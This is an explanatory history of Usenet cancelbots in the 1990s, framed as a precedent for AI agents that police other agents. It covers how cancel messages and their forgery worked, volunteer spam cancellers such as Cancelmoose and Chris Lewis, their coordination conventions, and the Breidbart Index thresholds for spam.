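# Usenet Cancelbots and Volunteer Enforcement as Precedents for AI Agents That Police Other Agents

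## How Usenet worked and how one message could delete another

Cancelbots were programs that volunteers ran in the 1990s to delete spam from Usenet, a worldwide discussion network with no owner. These volunteers had no official position, but they removed other people's messages from thousands of machines that belonged to strangers. Developers now use AI agents (AI systems that take actions over many steps with little human direction) to detect, report or stop abuse by other agents. They face the question of who may act against whom and on what authority, which Usenet's administrators debated thirty years ago.

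### A network without a centre

Usenet began in 1979 as a link between computers at Duke University and the University of North Carolina. *UseNet and Democratization* (Ford, 2026), a university course handout, describes how each site dialled its neighbours from time to time over ordinary telephone lines to exchange new messages. A site joined by finding one existing member willing to exchange messages with it. From 1986 a new protocol let messages travel over the internet. By the early 1990s millions of people at universities, in companies and at home were reading thousands of newsgroups.

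A newsgroup was a collection of messages, called articles or posts, on a named topic. For example, `comp.lang.c` covered the programming language C. The first part of a newsgroup's name showed which hierarchy it belonged to: `comp` for computing, `sci` for science, `rec` for recreation, and `alt` for groups that anyone could create without a vote. A reader connected to one server, usually at their university or internet provider, and read the copies of articles stored there.

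*Standard for Interchange of USENET Messages* (Horton and Adams, 1987) describes how those copies got there. It treats the network as a graph in which each computer is a node and each link has a list of the newsgroups that the neighbour takes. When an article arrives, the server stores it and forwards it to every neighbour that takes at least one of the article's newsgroups. Two mechanisms keep articles from circulating forever. Every article has a Message-ID, a unique string in angle brackets, and each server records the IDs it has seen and discards any article whose ID it has already recorded. Every article also has a Path line, to which each server adds its own name, and a server does not send an article to a neighbour already named there. Cancelbot operators later used both the Message-ID and the Path line for a second purpose.

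Each site owned its machines and chose which newsgroups to take, which neighbours to accept news from and how long to keep it. Nobody could order a site to carry anything. Skirvin (2009) explains this in *Cancel Messages*, the standing guide to the subject, which he last revised in 1999. Servers kept articles for a day to several weeks, then deleted them to make room. Skirvin warned that this routine expiry was by far the most common reason for a missing post.

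### The life of a cancel

The designers let authors withdraw their own articles by posting a cancel. A cancel is an ordinary article with one special header line, `Control: cancel <Message-ID>`, where the Message-ID identifies the article to delete.

Ann posts an article, and her server gives it the ID `<101@a.example>`. She regrets it and presses a key in her newsreader, the program she reads Usenet with. The newsreader composes a second article containing `Control: cancel <101@a.example>` and sends it to her server, which deletes the first article and passes the second to its neighbours. Each neighbour's software recognises the Control line, deletes its own copy of the first article if it has one, and passes the cancel on. The cancel spreads by flooding, like any other article, and should list the same newsgroups as its target so that it reaches the same servers. Most servers also filed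 a copy in a special newsgroup, `control` or `control.cancel`, where an author who suspected that someone else had cancelled their article could look for it. According to Skirvin, by the late 1990s many large servers kept cancels for only a few days, and some for only a few hours.

News took many routes at once, so a cancel sometimes arrived before the article it was meant to delete. Programmers handled this by having the server record the target's ID as already seen, so that it would discard the article as a duplicate when it arrived. *Son of 1036* (Spencer, 2010), a draft that served as the working standard through the 1990s, long before its formal publication, described this method and also changed the rule on forwarding. Horton and Adams had told servers not to forward a cancel that they could not carry out. Spencer told them to forward it regardless, because in some known cases an important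 cancel (for a copyright violation, say) had spread less widely than the article it targeted.

Usenet had no command to undo a cancellation. Spencer wanted servers to remove the target completely and at once. He reported that some sites had tried hiding cancelled articles instead, so that the local administrator could restore them, but administrators almost never did. In practice, an article deleted by mistake came back only if somebody posted it again.

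A cancel was formally a request, and Allbery and Lindsey (2009), in the later standard *Netnews Architecture and Protocols*, stated that no server is ever required to act on one. Administrators could let the software carry out cancels automatically, hold them for a person to review, or refuse them altogether. Skirvin listed America Online and the archive Dejanews among the sites that ignored every cancel, and an administrator named Dave Hayes ran what he called a "Site of Virtue", which ignored cancels and did not pass them on. Where the software acted automatically, though, a cancel deleted the message for everyone who read news from that server, and each cancel went out to a great many servers at once. Allbery and Lindsey warned anyone who writes or runs news software that merely poor decisions can turn into "devastating mistakes when amplified by the actions of thousands of hosts".

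### Cancelling in somebody else's name

Horton and Adams allowed only an article's author and the local news administrator to cancel it. The server checked this by taking the address in the cancel message's Sender line, or in its From line if it had no Sender line, and looking for the same address in the Sender or From line of the original article.

The test is weak because the person who posts an article, or that person's software, writes those lines. The server where the article enters the network can check them against its own user records, but a server five hops away has only the text. Anyone posting through a server whose operator was careless or complicit could copy Ann's address from her article into a cancel and pass the test on every machine that applied it.

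Spencer called forgery generally trivial and thought that only cryptographic authentication would be adequate. Comparing addresses was meant to prevent accidents and catch the most simple-minded forgers. He also thought it highly desirable that someone else be able to delete an article when its author was unavailable, uncooperative or malicious. So when the addresses did not match, his draft let a server either refer the matter to an administrator or proceed as if they had matched. He expressly ruled out quietly ignoring the cancel. A server that took the second option would delete an article at a stranger's request, even if the stranger had not forged the author's address.

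Allbery and Lindsey dropped the matching requirement in 2009, saying that it "only encouraged cancel issuers to conceal their identity and provided no security". They also noted that many sites were by then ignoring all cancels. Several people had proposed signed cancels during the 1990s, but none was in wide use when Skirvin last revised his guide. Ford points out that the cancelbots exploited the same lack of authentication that had made the spam possible.

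Since the software could not establish who was entitled to cancel, entitlement became a matter of convention. Skirvin's guide divides cancels into three classes.

Authors send first-person cancels to withdraw their own posts, which they may do for any reason within the limits set by the site and the newsgroup.

Second-person cancels come from people officially in charge of the author or of the place where the author posted. These people include the administrator of the author's site, the moderator of the newsgroup, the maintainers of its hierarchy, and anyone the author or administrator has authorised to act for them.

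Everyone else's cancels are third-person, and Skirvin wrote that administrators generally frowned on them unless they fell under one of a handful of exceptions. The exceptions covered

- posts that a newsgroup's moderator had not approved;
- the same message posted separately too many times, or to too many newsgroups at once;
- "spews", long runs of near-identical articles from a broken program or a malicious person;
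- binary files, such as pictures and software, in newsgroups meant for text;
- posts that someone had forged in the canceller's own name.

The scheme is untidy because moderators appear both in the second class and among the exceptions to the third, and a victim of forgery is arguably exercising an author's right over words the victim never wrote. The volunteers who hunted spam had no such connection to the articles they deleted. It is clearer to reserve the term "third-party cancel" for cancels like theirs, sent by someone who is neither the author nor responsible for the author's site or the newsgroup.

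### A cancel of 8 June 1997

Chris Lewis was one of the volunteers who cancelled spam in bulk. Skirvin reprinted one of Lewis's cancels as a model, which removed an advertisement posted to a newsgroup for recovering alcoholics.

| Line | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 8 Jun 1997 15:43:37 GMT | Time of posting |
| Path | ends in `despams.ocunix.on.ca!cyberspam!not-for-mail` | Route taken, plus a label giving the reason for the cancel |
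| From | `clewis@ferret.ocunix.on.ca` | The canceller's own address |
| Approved | the same address | Moderated newsgroups require this line; elsewhere it is optional |
| X-Cancelled-by | the same address | Where to complain |
| Sender | `Photorep45@ibm.net` | The spammer's address, copied from the target |
| Newsgroups | `alt.recovery.aa` | The target's newsgroup, so that the cancel follows it |
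| Subject | `cmsg cancel` and the target's ID | An older form of the command, for servers that look for it here |
| Control | `cancel <5ne625$f2b$25@news.internetmci.com>` | The command itself |
| X-No-Archive | Yes | Asks public archives not to keep the message |
| X-Spam-Type | WOODSIDE | Lewis's name for this run of spam |
| Lines | 7 | Length of the text below the headers |

Lewis forged the Sender line. Under the rule of Horton and Adams, a server checks the Sender address if there is one, and here it finds the spammer's address, which matches the original message. Lewis also put his own name three lines higher, which the software did not require. Someone who wanted to delete in secret could have sent the same message with only the false name.

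The seven lines of text at the bottom were for people, and servers ignored them. They gave the original message's subject, the site it came from, the addresses for complaints about that site, and three running totals. Lewis had counted 1,041 spams of this type from this one user, 503 of them that day. The total for the type is written as "1.758", presumably 1,758 with a full stop for the comma, since it can hardly be smaller than one user's count. The message included these figures as evidence for the deletion, so anyone who doubted Lewis could check them.

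### Three conventions

Skirvin gave three reasons why third-party cancels should follow a common format, and a separate convention addressed each one. People should be able to identify the canceller, no article needed to be cancelled more than once, and sites should be able to refuse any kind of cancel they disliked.

Every legitimate third-party cancel had an X-Cancelled-By line with an email address. Skirvin took the line to mean that the canceller would also answer mail sent to that address, and in 1998 he tightened the wording to require that the address's owner read the mail. Nothing enforced the rule. The operator of the most prolific bot of the time never replied to complaints, and the bot's cancels kept working.

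Several volunteers might spot the same spam within minutes. Without some coordination, each would send a cancel, and every server would have to receive, store and forward them all. The solution was a naming rule called `$alz`, after Rich Salz, who wrote the widely used news server program InterNetNews. Under this rule, a canceller forms the cancel's Message-ID by putting `cancel.` in front of the target's Message-ID. Skirvin's reprint of Lewis's message leaves out the Message-ID line, but Skirvin notes that the message followed the rule, so the ID must have been `<cancel.5ne625$f2b$25@news.internetmci.com>`. A second volunteer cancelling the same advertisement would produce the same ID. Servers discard any article whose ID they have already seen, so each server processes and forwards only the first cancel it receives. The cancellers did not even have to know of each other.

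The drawback was that anyone could work out in advance which ID a future cancel would have. A spammer could post a harmless article under that ID first, and servers would then discard the real cancel as a duplicate. Administrators discussed this trick in December 2003, in a mailing-list thread titled *spammer using cancel evading technique*. One proposal was for servers to reject any article whose ID began with `cancel.` unless it canceled the article named in the rest of the ID. This would not have affected ordinary users, because newsreaders gave their own cancels random IDs that spammers could not guess.

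**The pseudosite.** The third convention was the pseudosite, a made-up site name that the canceller added to the Path line before sending a cancel, as if the message had already passed through a machine with that name. Lewis used `cyberspam`. Server software could already refuse articles according to the names in their Path, so an administrator who did not want spam cancels only had to add `cyberspam` to a list of names to refuse. *Default ME entry in sample/newsfeeds* (Allbery, 2000) quotes the comments in InterNetNews's own configuration file, which explained this method and suggested four names to exclude: `cyberspam`, `spewcancel`, `bincancel` for binary files, and `udpcancel` for cancels meant to force a whole site to control its spammers.

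A canceller removing a binary file wrote both a specific and a general label into the Path, as `bincancel!cyberspam`. A site could refuse `bincancel` to keep its binaries while still accepting the deletion of spam, or refuse `cyberspam` to reject every class of cancel. Sites could filter on any name in the Path, so they could also list `despams.ocunix.on.ca` to refuse cancels that came through Lewis's machine, whatever their reason. The practice has died out, but InterNetNews' current manual page, *newsfeeds* (2025), still documents the mechanism.

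This gave administrators a real way to refuse cancels, and it took no effort from the canceller. But an administrator had to know about the option and act on it; otherwise the deletions went through. Some older server programs also had no simple way to exclude a name. The label was voluntary, so a canceller with bad intentions could leave it out, and the cancel would then pass through every exclusion list on the network. All three conventions made honest cancellers accountable but did nothing to stop dishonest ones.

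### What set a cancelbot apart

A cancelbot is a program that finds articles matching a pattern and sends a cancel for each. A human operator sets it up and chooses the pattern. According to Goldman's *War of the Cancelbots*, it works by forging the identity of the original poster, which Lewis's message does in the Sender line.

In November 1996, the hacker magazine Phrack published the code of one such program, written by Dimitri Vulis. It ran as a client of ordinary news servers. The operator listed the servers and specified, for each one, whether the program should check it for new articles and whether and how to send it cancels. Vulis called the program "content-blind" because it examined only the headers of an article, never the text. The term is somewhat misleading, because the headers include the author's address and the subject, so a bot that reads only headers can still delete everything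 one person writes.

Usenet's other ways of removing unwanted articles differed from a cancelbot in whose copy disappeared and who decided to remove it.

A killfile is a list of people or subjects that a reader chooses to hide in their own newsreader. The hidden articles stay on the server, and everybody else still sees them. Ford counts this among the reasons Usenet's informal sanctions failed as the network grew, since a killfile protects one person and leaves the newsgroup unchanged.

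A server filter works on the site's own copy of an article, and the administrator's decisions about what to filter apply to everyone who reads news there. The University of Toronto's *narf filt* describes one such filter as very aggressive and warns that people may disagree violently with some of its policy. The filter also rejected cancels for spam that it would have blocked anyway, because a site that never stored an article doesn't need a request to delete it. A reader who objects can complain to an identifiable person or move to another provider, and other sites can still get the article by another route.

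In a moderated newsgroup, the moderator reviews each post before it goes out to other servers. The poster's server mails the post to the moderator, who either rejects it or adds an Approved line and sends it out. Servers that list the group as moderated must refuse articles without that line. A rejected post appears nowhere. This gives moderators wider power than any filter has, but only within the newsgroup, and people who post there have chosen a moderated group.

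A cancelbot operator had as much reach as a moderator without holding the position. The operator could remove articles that were already public from every server that carried out cancels, in any newsgroup where the bot's pattern matched. The operator owned none of those servers and was not accountable to their readers. Each server's administrator shared in the decision by leaving cancels switched on, and could have blocked these cancels by listing `cyberspam` as an excluded site. Readers had no say, and most would never learn that an article had been there.

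## Who ran the cancelbots, 1993 to 1999

Richard Depew, a professor of microbiology, was among the first to try deleting other people's articles by program. In 1993 he grew tired of anonymous posts in the science newsgroups and wrote a script to cancel them. Goldman writes that Depew planned to do this only in the `sci` hierarchy. But Handler (1995), in *Re: San Francisco Editorial*, a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts, recalled that Depew wanted to cancel every post from anon.penet.fi in any of the seven main hierarchies. Anon.penet.fi was a Finnish service that hid senders' names.

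Depew set the rule, and the script chose and deleted articles by itself. It ran for about twelve hours and, by Goldman's account, cancelled a single anonymous post before it went out of control. Other users flooded Depew's mailbox and started a newsgroup, `alt.fan.dick-depew`, to mock him. Handler wrote with some satisfaction that the net had beaten Depew down. In the same message he called the people who cancelled spam a good thing, so he evidently did not object to all deletion by outsiders.

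### The Green Card advertisement

Spam gave the technique a target that few people would defend. On 12 April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, married lawyers in Phoenix, Arizona, advertised their help with the US "Green Card Lottery", a draw for residence permits that people could enter by mailing a card with their name and address. They had posted the advertisement a few times before, according to Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur who traced how the word "spam" came into use. In April they hired a programmer, whose short script sent it to every newsgroup it could. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* gives the number of newsgroups as 5,500, Goldman as 5,000 to 6,000 of the 9,000 that existed then, and Ford as roughly 6,000.

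The script posted a separate article to each newsgroup instead of crossposting. A crossposted article lists several newsgroups, and each server stores only one copy. Newsreaders kept track of crossposted articles, so someone who had read one in one newsgroup would not see it again in another. With separate copies, a person who followed ten newsgroups saw the advertisement ten times, and each server had to store a copy for every newsgroup it carried.

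Users retaliated against the lawyers and their provider, Internet Direct, with thousands of angry emails, and one person in Australia sent 1,000 fake enquiries a day. Internet Direct's mail computer crashed repeatedly, and after three days the company closed the account. Finn Brunton's history *Spam* (2013), as quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review's piece of the same name, lists Usenet's defenses as "telecommunications attacks, social intimidation, and plaintive appeals for good behavior". These methods could not remove the advertisement from a server.

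They did not discourage the lawyers either. December (1994), in *From the Nets*, reported on 1 June that the couple had told the New York Times and CBS that they would keep advertising and help other businesses do the same. By then Netcom, another provider, had closed Canter's account and announced that it chose not to carry his messages. But a spammer who lost one account could open another. The couple later claimed to have made $100,000 from an advertisement that cost them almost nothing.

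In mid-June they ran the script again. The second run reached 1,000 newsgroups, according to a Wikipedia article that History of Information's *Commercial Spaming Starts with the "Green Card Spam"* quotes. This time Arnt Gulbrandsen, a Norwegian programmer, deleted the copies. By Gulbrandsen's own account, in a post of 16 June that Ford quotes, writing the program took about a minute, and it was sending cancels in less than an hour. (The Wikipedia article shortens the hour to minutes.)

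It is believable that Gulbrandsen wrote the program in a minute, because its task was so narrow. He had already decided which advertisement to remove, which was the only step that needed judgement. The program only had to find the copies and send a cancel for each.

If "cancelbot" means any program that finds articles by a pattern and cancels them, Depew's came a year before Gulbrandsen's, which Ford and History of Information both call the first. Goldman gives both accounts, dating the public's first notice of cancelbots to Depew and then describing them as a response to Canter and Siegel. It is safer to call Gulbrandsen's program the earliest well-documented cancelbot aimed at spam. It probably also mattered more than Depew's. Techdirt credits it with helping to establish the norm that people could block and remove spam, whereas Depew's script had mostly led people to distrust cancelbots.

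### Cancelmoose

At first nobody coordinated the cancellations. When an advertisement for a thigh cream called Skinny Dip spread across Usenet soon after the Green Card affair, several people independently ran bots to cancel it, and the bots also caused havoc. The convention that gives every cancel of the same article the same ID addressed this problem.

The entry *Cancelmoose[tm]* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, describes the spam cancels of mid-1994 as irregular and disorganised. It credits an anonymous volunteer who used the name Cancelmoose with setting a better example. After sending cancels, Cancelmoose posted a notice to three newsgroups where administrators discussed policy and abuse: `news.admin.policy`, `news.admin.misc` and `alt.current-events.net-abuse`. Cancels alone were close to invisible because few readers looked in the `control` newsgroup. The notices let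 people find out what Cancelmoose had deleted and object to it.

People sent objections to Cancelmoose at an address on anon.penet.fi, the service whose users Depew had tried to silence. Goldman wrote that all of Cancelmoose's messages passed through it, but Handler had already called a similar claim a common misconception. According to Handler, Cancelmoose used the Finnish service only to receive comments, and sent the cancels by connecting directly to the news server of a university in Norway. Gulbrandsen worked at that university, and Handler added that Gulbrandsen had written the cancelbots then in use against spam. Handler found the coincidence strange but drew no conclusion from it. A remote login doesn't reveal where the user was, and according to the Jargon File, nobody knows who Cancelmoose was.

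The best-known case came in December 1994, when Michael Wolff advertised his book *Net Chat* in 150 newsgroups. Cancelmoose cancelled every copy a few days later. Goldman, relying on a guide from the net-abuse newsgroups, considered "bot" a misnomer for such a program because a person had to start it each time. Somebody had to notice the advertisement and judge that it had gone to too many newsgroups before launching the program, which then produced the forged cancels.

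Deciding what counted as spam involved a lot of discretion. Goldman wrote that no fixed number of copies made a message spam, and Wolff's advertisement had reached about a fortieth as many newsgroups as the Green Card one. Because of the delay, people who read their newsgroups daily had probably seen the advertisement before it disappeared, so the cancels mostly spared those who came later.

Goldman called Cancelmoose "the silent, benevolent censor". Cancelmoose was not silent, and announced the deletions in three newsgroups, but many people agreed about the benevolence. The Jargon File reports near-unanimous support from the readers of those newsgroups and praises Cancelmoose as "fair, even-handed, and quick to respond to comments and criticism". The guide that Goldman quotes has nearly the same sentence, so one presumably copied the other and they count as one testimonial. That support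 also came from people who followed administrators' discussions, a small and unusual part of Usenet's millions of readers.

Even supporters could be uneasy about the method. Handler was drafting a proposal that would have ended forged cancels by letting only an article's author, or the administrator of the server it came from, cancel it. The one problem Handler saw was that it would also stop Cancelmoose and the other spam cancellers.

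By early 1995 others had taken up the work and, according to the Jargon File, behaved as well as Cancelmoose had. That February one group, the Judges List, was circulating its own guide to cancels in the administrators' newsgroups, and an anonymous reader forwarded it to the Cypherpunks list as *Judge not…* (1995). By early 1997 Cancelmoose had retired and was promoting NoCeM, a system of advisory notices meant to make cancels unnecessary.

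### Chris Lewis and Jonathan Kamens

Chris Lewis, a systems architect at the telecommunications company Nortel in Canada, started running cancelbots more or less by accident. In December 1994 an attacker known as CrackerBuster wrecked two newsgroups, and Lewis did much of the cleanup. Skirvin writes that when Lewis had finished, he realised he had a fully working cancelbot.

A cancelbot has to find its targets as well as cancel them. Finding them was presumably the easier part of the clean-up, because the damage was in two known newsgroups, while ordinary spam could appear in any of thousands. Lewis obtained newer detection software from Jonathan Kamens and then became, in Skirvin's words, Usenet's "most prominent major spam canceller". Skirvin mentions Kamens in only half a sentence, which establishes that the detection and cancelling software had different authors but not how much Kamens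 did after handing over his part.

People supplied some of the detection as well. Readers reported suspected spam to the net-abuse newsgroups, and volunteers there investigated before anyone sent cancels.

Skirvin's advice to would-be operators shows roughly what a person still had to do once the software worked. Before starting, operators were supposed to decide which kinds of post they would cancel, whether they might widen the criteria later, and what they would do if the people responsible for a hierarchy asked to be included or left out. They then had to set the program's parameters, keep them up to date, and monitor the program to make sure it worked. They were also supposed to announce their cancels in `news.admin.net-abuse.bulletins` with a sample of the deleted message, and notify both the poster and the poster's site.

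Complaints took up much of the operators' time. Skirvin insisted that operators read them, even if they did not answer every insult, because only a complaint would tell them that a bot was cancelling something it shouldn't. The volunteers therefore relied on the people they had wronged to catch their mistakes, and those people first had to notice that an article was missing.

The work carried personal risks. Skirvin told operators to expect floods of hostile email and attempts to break into their computers. He recommended an unlisted phone number, a good lawyer, and an employer who would not dismiss them at the first complaint. No court had ruled on third-party cancels. His best guess was that they were legal in the United States if they did not depend on a message's content, but a spammer could still make an operator spend time and money on a lawsuit the spammer was bound to lose.

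Volunteers tried to keep the tools out of inexperienced hands. Skirvin compared giving someone a cancelbot to "handing out loaded guns with no safeties", and reported a general understanding that only people able to write their own would get one. He told them to test it first in a newsgroup that existed only on their own server, to ask themselves whether they could operate it while drunk, and to write to Lewis for advice once they had the basics working. Lewis thus became an informal adviser to newcomers, though he couldn't stop anyone who didn't consult him. The restriction depended on everyone with working code keeping it private, and Phrack printed Vulis's program in November 1996.

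The last revision of Skirvin's guide, in September 1999, lists Depew as Usenet's main canceller of misplaced binary files, which were an accepted target for third-party cancels. In 1993 he had provoked great anger by using the same kind of tool to delete anonymous posts.

### How much they deleted

The surviving figures come from the cancellers themselves. Cancelmoose's web site published monthly counts, and Lewis gave Wired two estimates in April 1998 while organising a moratorium on spam cancels. About forty other volunteers joined him, but Cosmo Roadkill, one of the most active cancellers, kept cancelling spam.

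| Period | Figure | Average per day | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | about 100,000 spam messages identified | 3,200 | Cancelmoose's web site |
| October 1996 | about 275,000 spam messages identified | 8,900 | Cancelmoose's web site |
| Lewis's busiest period, before April 1998 | 250,000 messages cancelled a month | 8,300 | Lewis |
| April 1998 | spam and cancels together up to 80% of Usenet's text traffic | not given | Lewis |

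The daily averages are simple divisions of the monthly figures, and the real numbers must have varied a good deal.

At 8,300 cancels a day, Lewis's bot would have sent one roughly every ten seconds, so he can't have read all the messages it cancelled. Gulbrandsen had picked out one advertisement, and Cancelmoose had started the program for each new one. Lewis's software must have selected most of the individual messages, while he made decisions about the criteria, the campaigns worth investigating and the complaints. This was much closer to what Depew had attempted, except that Lewis was deleting material administrators had agreed to treat as abuse.

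Lewis's peak is close to the October 1996 total on Cancelmoose's site, which suggests that Lewis alone sent a large part of all spam cancels. The comparison is rough because Wired did not date the peak, and the site counted spam found, which may differ from the number of cancels sent.

The 80% figure is harder to interpret because it includes the cancels. If it refers to the number of articles, and every spam message drew one cancel, then spam made up 40% of the traffic and the volunteers' cancels another 40%. If Lewis meant the volume of text, spam's share would be higher, since cancels were usually short. He also offered the figure as an upper limit, when he wanted providers to take the problem seriously, and no outside count exists to check it against. Still, under the lower estimate of spam's share, the cancels were using a substantial part of the network's capacity for text.

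By then many administrators had stopped accepting the volunteers' cancels but still benefited from them. InternetNews' *Anti-Spam Moratorium Targets ISPs* quotes a complaint from Lewis's group that a growing number of such sites were "implicitly relying on the spam cancelers" to remove much of the spam upstream. If a site's neighbours carried out a cancel before passing the spam on, the site never received the spam, even if it refused cancels itself. Legitimate articles cancelled by mistake could be lost in the same way, so refusing cancels only partly protected a site's readers from the volunteers' errors.

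## What could be cancelled: counting copies instead of judging content

A bot that sent a cancel every ten seconds needed a rule that a program could apply and a stranger could check afterwards. The volunteers chose to cancel messages that had too many copies, in principle regardless of what they said.

*Current Usenet spam thresholds and guidelines* (Skirvin and Lewis, 1998) set out the rule as most cancellers then applied it. It defined the offence, excessive multi-posting, as "too many separate copies of a substantively identical article". "Spam" originally meant only this, but Skirvin and Lewis also used it for excessive crossposting, where someone posts many articles that each go to several newsgroups. The same limit applied to advertisements, insults, off-topic rants and appeals for good causes.

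There was a reasonable case for treating quantity as a harm in itself. The Judges List's guide to cancels, *Judge not…*, assumed that a typical newsgroup had 36,000 readers. If each reader spends one second on the subject line, a single article takes up ten hours of their combined time. The guide used this calculation to persuade people to withdraw their own mistaken posts, but it also applies to spam. A hundred copies, one in each of a hundred such newsgroups, would take up a thousand hours, however worthy the message.

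### The Breidbart Index

Crossposting complicates the count. An article crossposted to fifty newsgroups is still one article, but it bothers more people than an article in one newsgroup. Seth Breidbart, a long-time hacker according to the Jargon File's entry *Breidbart Index*, devised a measure that falls between counting articles and counting newsgroups. For each copy of a message, take the square root of the number of newsgroups it went to, then add up the results:

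BI = √n₁ + √n₂ + … + √nₖ

Here k is the number of copies, and n₁ is the number of newsgroups that the first copy went to. Skirvin and Lewis gave the example of two copies, one in 9 newsgroups and one in 16, which score 3 + 4 = 7. Cancellers could remove a message once its copies scored 20 or more within 45 days. (The Jargon File puts the limit at more than 20, which would spare someone who posted exactly twenty separate copies.)

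The table shows three ways to reach 100 newsgroups, with scores on Breidbart's index and on two variants explained below.

| Method | BI | BI2 | SBI, with replies sent to one newsgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate articles | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 articles, each crossposted to 10 newsgroups | 31.6 | 65.8 | 20.8 |
| 1 article crossposted to all 100 | 10 | 55 | 5.5 |

On the ordinary index, the first two are spam and the third is not. More generally, k copies spread evenly over N newsgroups score √(kN). With 100 newsgroups, four copies score 20, which counts as spam, while three score about 17.3, which does not.

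The single article is probably an idealisation. Skirvin and Lewis wrote that no single article could reach the limit, because it would have to go to 400 newsgroups, more than Usenet's software allowed. They also wrote that under the index a poster could reach about 125 newsgroups at most. The formula alone doesn't produce that figure, but it would make sense if one article could list only about forty newsgroups, since three articles of that size score about 19. A real poster would then have needed three articles to reach 100 newsgroups and still stayed under the limit.

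So the index gave advertisers a reason to crosspost, which was easier on servers and readers than posting separate copies, but little reason to reach fewer newsgroups. It also did not measure abuse that depended on where an article went. Skirvin and Lewis mentioned people who tried to start a fight by crossposting instructions for cooking a cat to `alt.tasteless` and a newsgroup for cat owners. Such a post scores √2, or about 1.4. They considered this behaviour bad, but outside the scope of their guidelines.

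The two variants were meant to be stricter about crossposting. BI2 is the average of the ordinary index and the total number of newsgroups, and would have limited a single article to about 35 newsgroups. The Skirvin-Breidbart Index, or SBI, replaces the number of newsgroups in that average with the number that replies will go to, which a poster can set in a header line. A poster who directs all replies to one newsgroup therefore gets a much lower score. Only the Dutch `nl` hierarchy had adopted the SBI by 1998, and nobody used BI2 to decide on cancels.

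The 45 days were a sliding window, so ten copies a day for three days counted as thirty. Skirvin and Lewis recommended crossposting an article to at most ten newsgroups, no more than once every two weeks. At most four such articles fit into 45 days, and together they score about 12.6.

Their own guidelines show how much the method of posting mattered. Skirvin crossposted the document to three newsgroups every week. Seven issues can fall within 45 days, for a score of 7 × √3, or about 12.1. If he had posted a separate copy to each newsgroup, the score would have been 21, and under his own rule anyone could have cancelled the guidelines as spam.

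### Stopping just short

Cancelmoose refused to say how many copies were too many, expecting people to post one fewer, according to the *news.admin.net-abuse FAQ* (1996). The FAQ gives 20 as the least disputed figure but says it is approximate, since a couple of 19-copy spams would sharply lower it. It also records a much stricter threshold of more than five separate copies within ten days, proposed by Rahul Dhesi, an early supporter of cancelbots.

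Secrecy also caused a problem for people who wanted to stay within the rule, because they had to guess the limit. In January 1995 a woman named Carol crossposted one message to ten newsgroups. Someone in the net-abuse newsgroup noticed that the name of one of the ten came very early in the alphabet, concluded that a program was working through the whole list of newsgroups, and raised the alarm. A subscriber to the Cypherpunks list then put the total in the hundreds. Duvos (1995), in *All I did was properly crosspost!*, corrected the count and added that he believed Cancelmoose's limit was 50 newsgroups, but neither he nor Carol's accusers knew the actual limit. Under the later rule, anyone could have calculated that her message scored 3.2.

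By October 1995 the cancellers were publishing numerical thresholds for spam. The internet engineer Paul Vixie copied one of their notices to a mailing list for network operators, where someone had asked for a concise definition of spam. The notice in Vixie's message, *Re: Legislative Relief* (1995), set the limit at 20 separate copies, recently lowered from 25. For crossposted articles, the threshold was at least five copies and an index above 30, though the notice also gave the general consensus as simply an index of 20.

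Publishing the number was probably the better choice. A spammer who stopped at 19 copies still posted far fewer than the thousands of copies of the Green Card advertisement, and the sliding window kept the spammer from posting another 19 the next day. A program could calculate the index, but the cancellers kept some discretion and had to judge for themselves whether a spammer was sorry. Anyone over the limit could avoid further cancels by making an obvious effort to stop, which included a public promise in a net-abuse newsgroup. In 1995 the cancellers had demanded an apology as well. According to the Jargon File, they would often reset the count for someone who convinced them that the spam was an accident.

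### When two messages count as one

The index requires someone to decide which articles are copies of the same message. Skirvin and Lewis counted articles as "substantively identical" if they were

- the same byte for byte;
- the same except for small changes to suit each newsgroup;
- advertisements for the same service;
- nothing but the same signature, the block of text that a newsreader adds at the end of a post;
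- quotations of other people's posts with the same text added.

Without the second item, a spammer could have escaped the rule by putting each newsgroup's name in the first line. In a straw poll in the administrators' newsgroups in December 1994, as many as 90% of respondents thought cancelling such customised copies was justified. The third item required cancellers to understand the messages, because two advertisements for the same law firm might not share a sentence. The rule was neutral about which messages to remove, but cancellers had to look at content to apply it.

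Volunteers stretched the rule further for "Make Money Fast", a pyramid scheme letter that each new recruit posted again. Copies counted together even if different people had posted them. Years earlier, the letter's count had passed 20, and it stayed above 20 because new copies kept appearing. Volunteers without scanning software had to check the count by hand, which took a great deal of time and always gave the same result for this letter. They therefore declared it "cancel-on-sight", so anyone who found a copy could cancel it without counting.

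If someone posted the letter once, in one newsgroup, it had a score of 1, but cancellers still deleted it because of what other people had posted. The volume rule justified this exception, but in practice cancellers recognised the letter's text and deleted it. Skirvin reported in 1999 that no other spam had this status, and that administrators were still working out how to give it to other spam.

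### Grounds that did not depend on the index

"Spew" had a narrow definition at first. The 1995 notice that Vixie copied used the word only for broken gateways (programs that pass messages between networks) reposting old articles under new Message-IDs. By 1999 the word also covered deliberate floods. Skirvin wrote that nearly everyone approved of cancelling spews but that there was no accepted definition, and that the working test was "I know it when I see it". A US Supreme Court justice made that phrase famous in a 1964 obscenity case, so it is an odd standard for a system that was not supposed to judge content. The test probably caused little trouble in clear cases, such as a program posting the same article every few seconds.

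Even a single copy of a binary file could be cancelled if it was posted outside the newsgroups set aside for binaries. Pictures and programs took up far more disk space than text, and many sites did not want to carry them elsewhere. Cancellers went by the file's size and the newsgroup it was in, regardless of what it showed. Van Essen's posting guide for players of the computer game Doom warned that at least one automated cancelbot was looking for misplaced binaries.

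It was hard to know which newsgroups allowed binary files. Some had "binaries" in their names, but others had their own customs. In *filtering binaries in non binary groups?*, Cummings (2000) reported that customers complained when his server's filter removed files from `alt.multimedia.tk`. He assumed that the filter relied on the newsgroup's name. The same problem affected cancels in December 2002, when Hensema (2002) asked a canceller to leave `linux.kernel` alone. That newsgroup carried a mailing list for developers of the Linux operating system, who sometimes sent each other code changes in binary form. In the thread *bincancels in linux.kernel*, the canceller explained that he had exempted the well-known binary hierarchies but had never considered the `linux` newsgroups because he did not knowingly receive them. He stopped as soon as he heard of the problem. He also pointed out that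 binary cancels had "nothing to do with spam", which he did not regard as the only kind of abuse.

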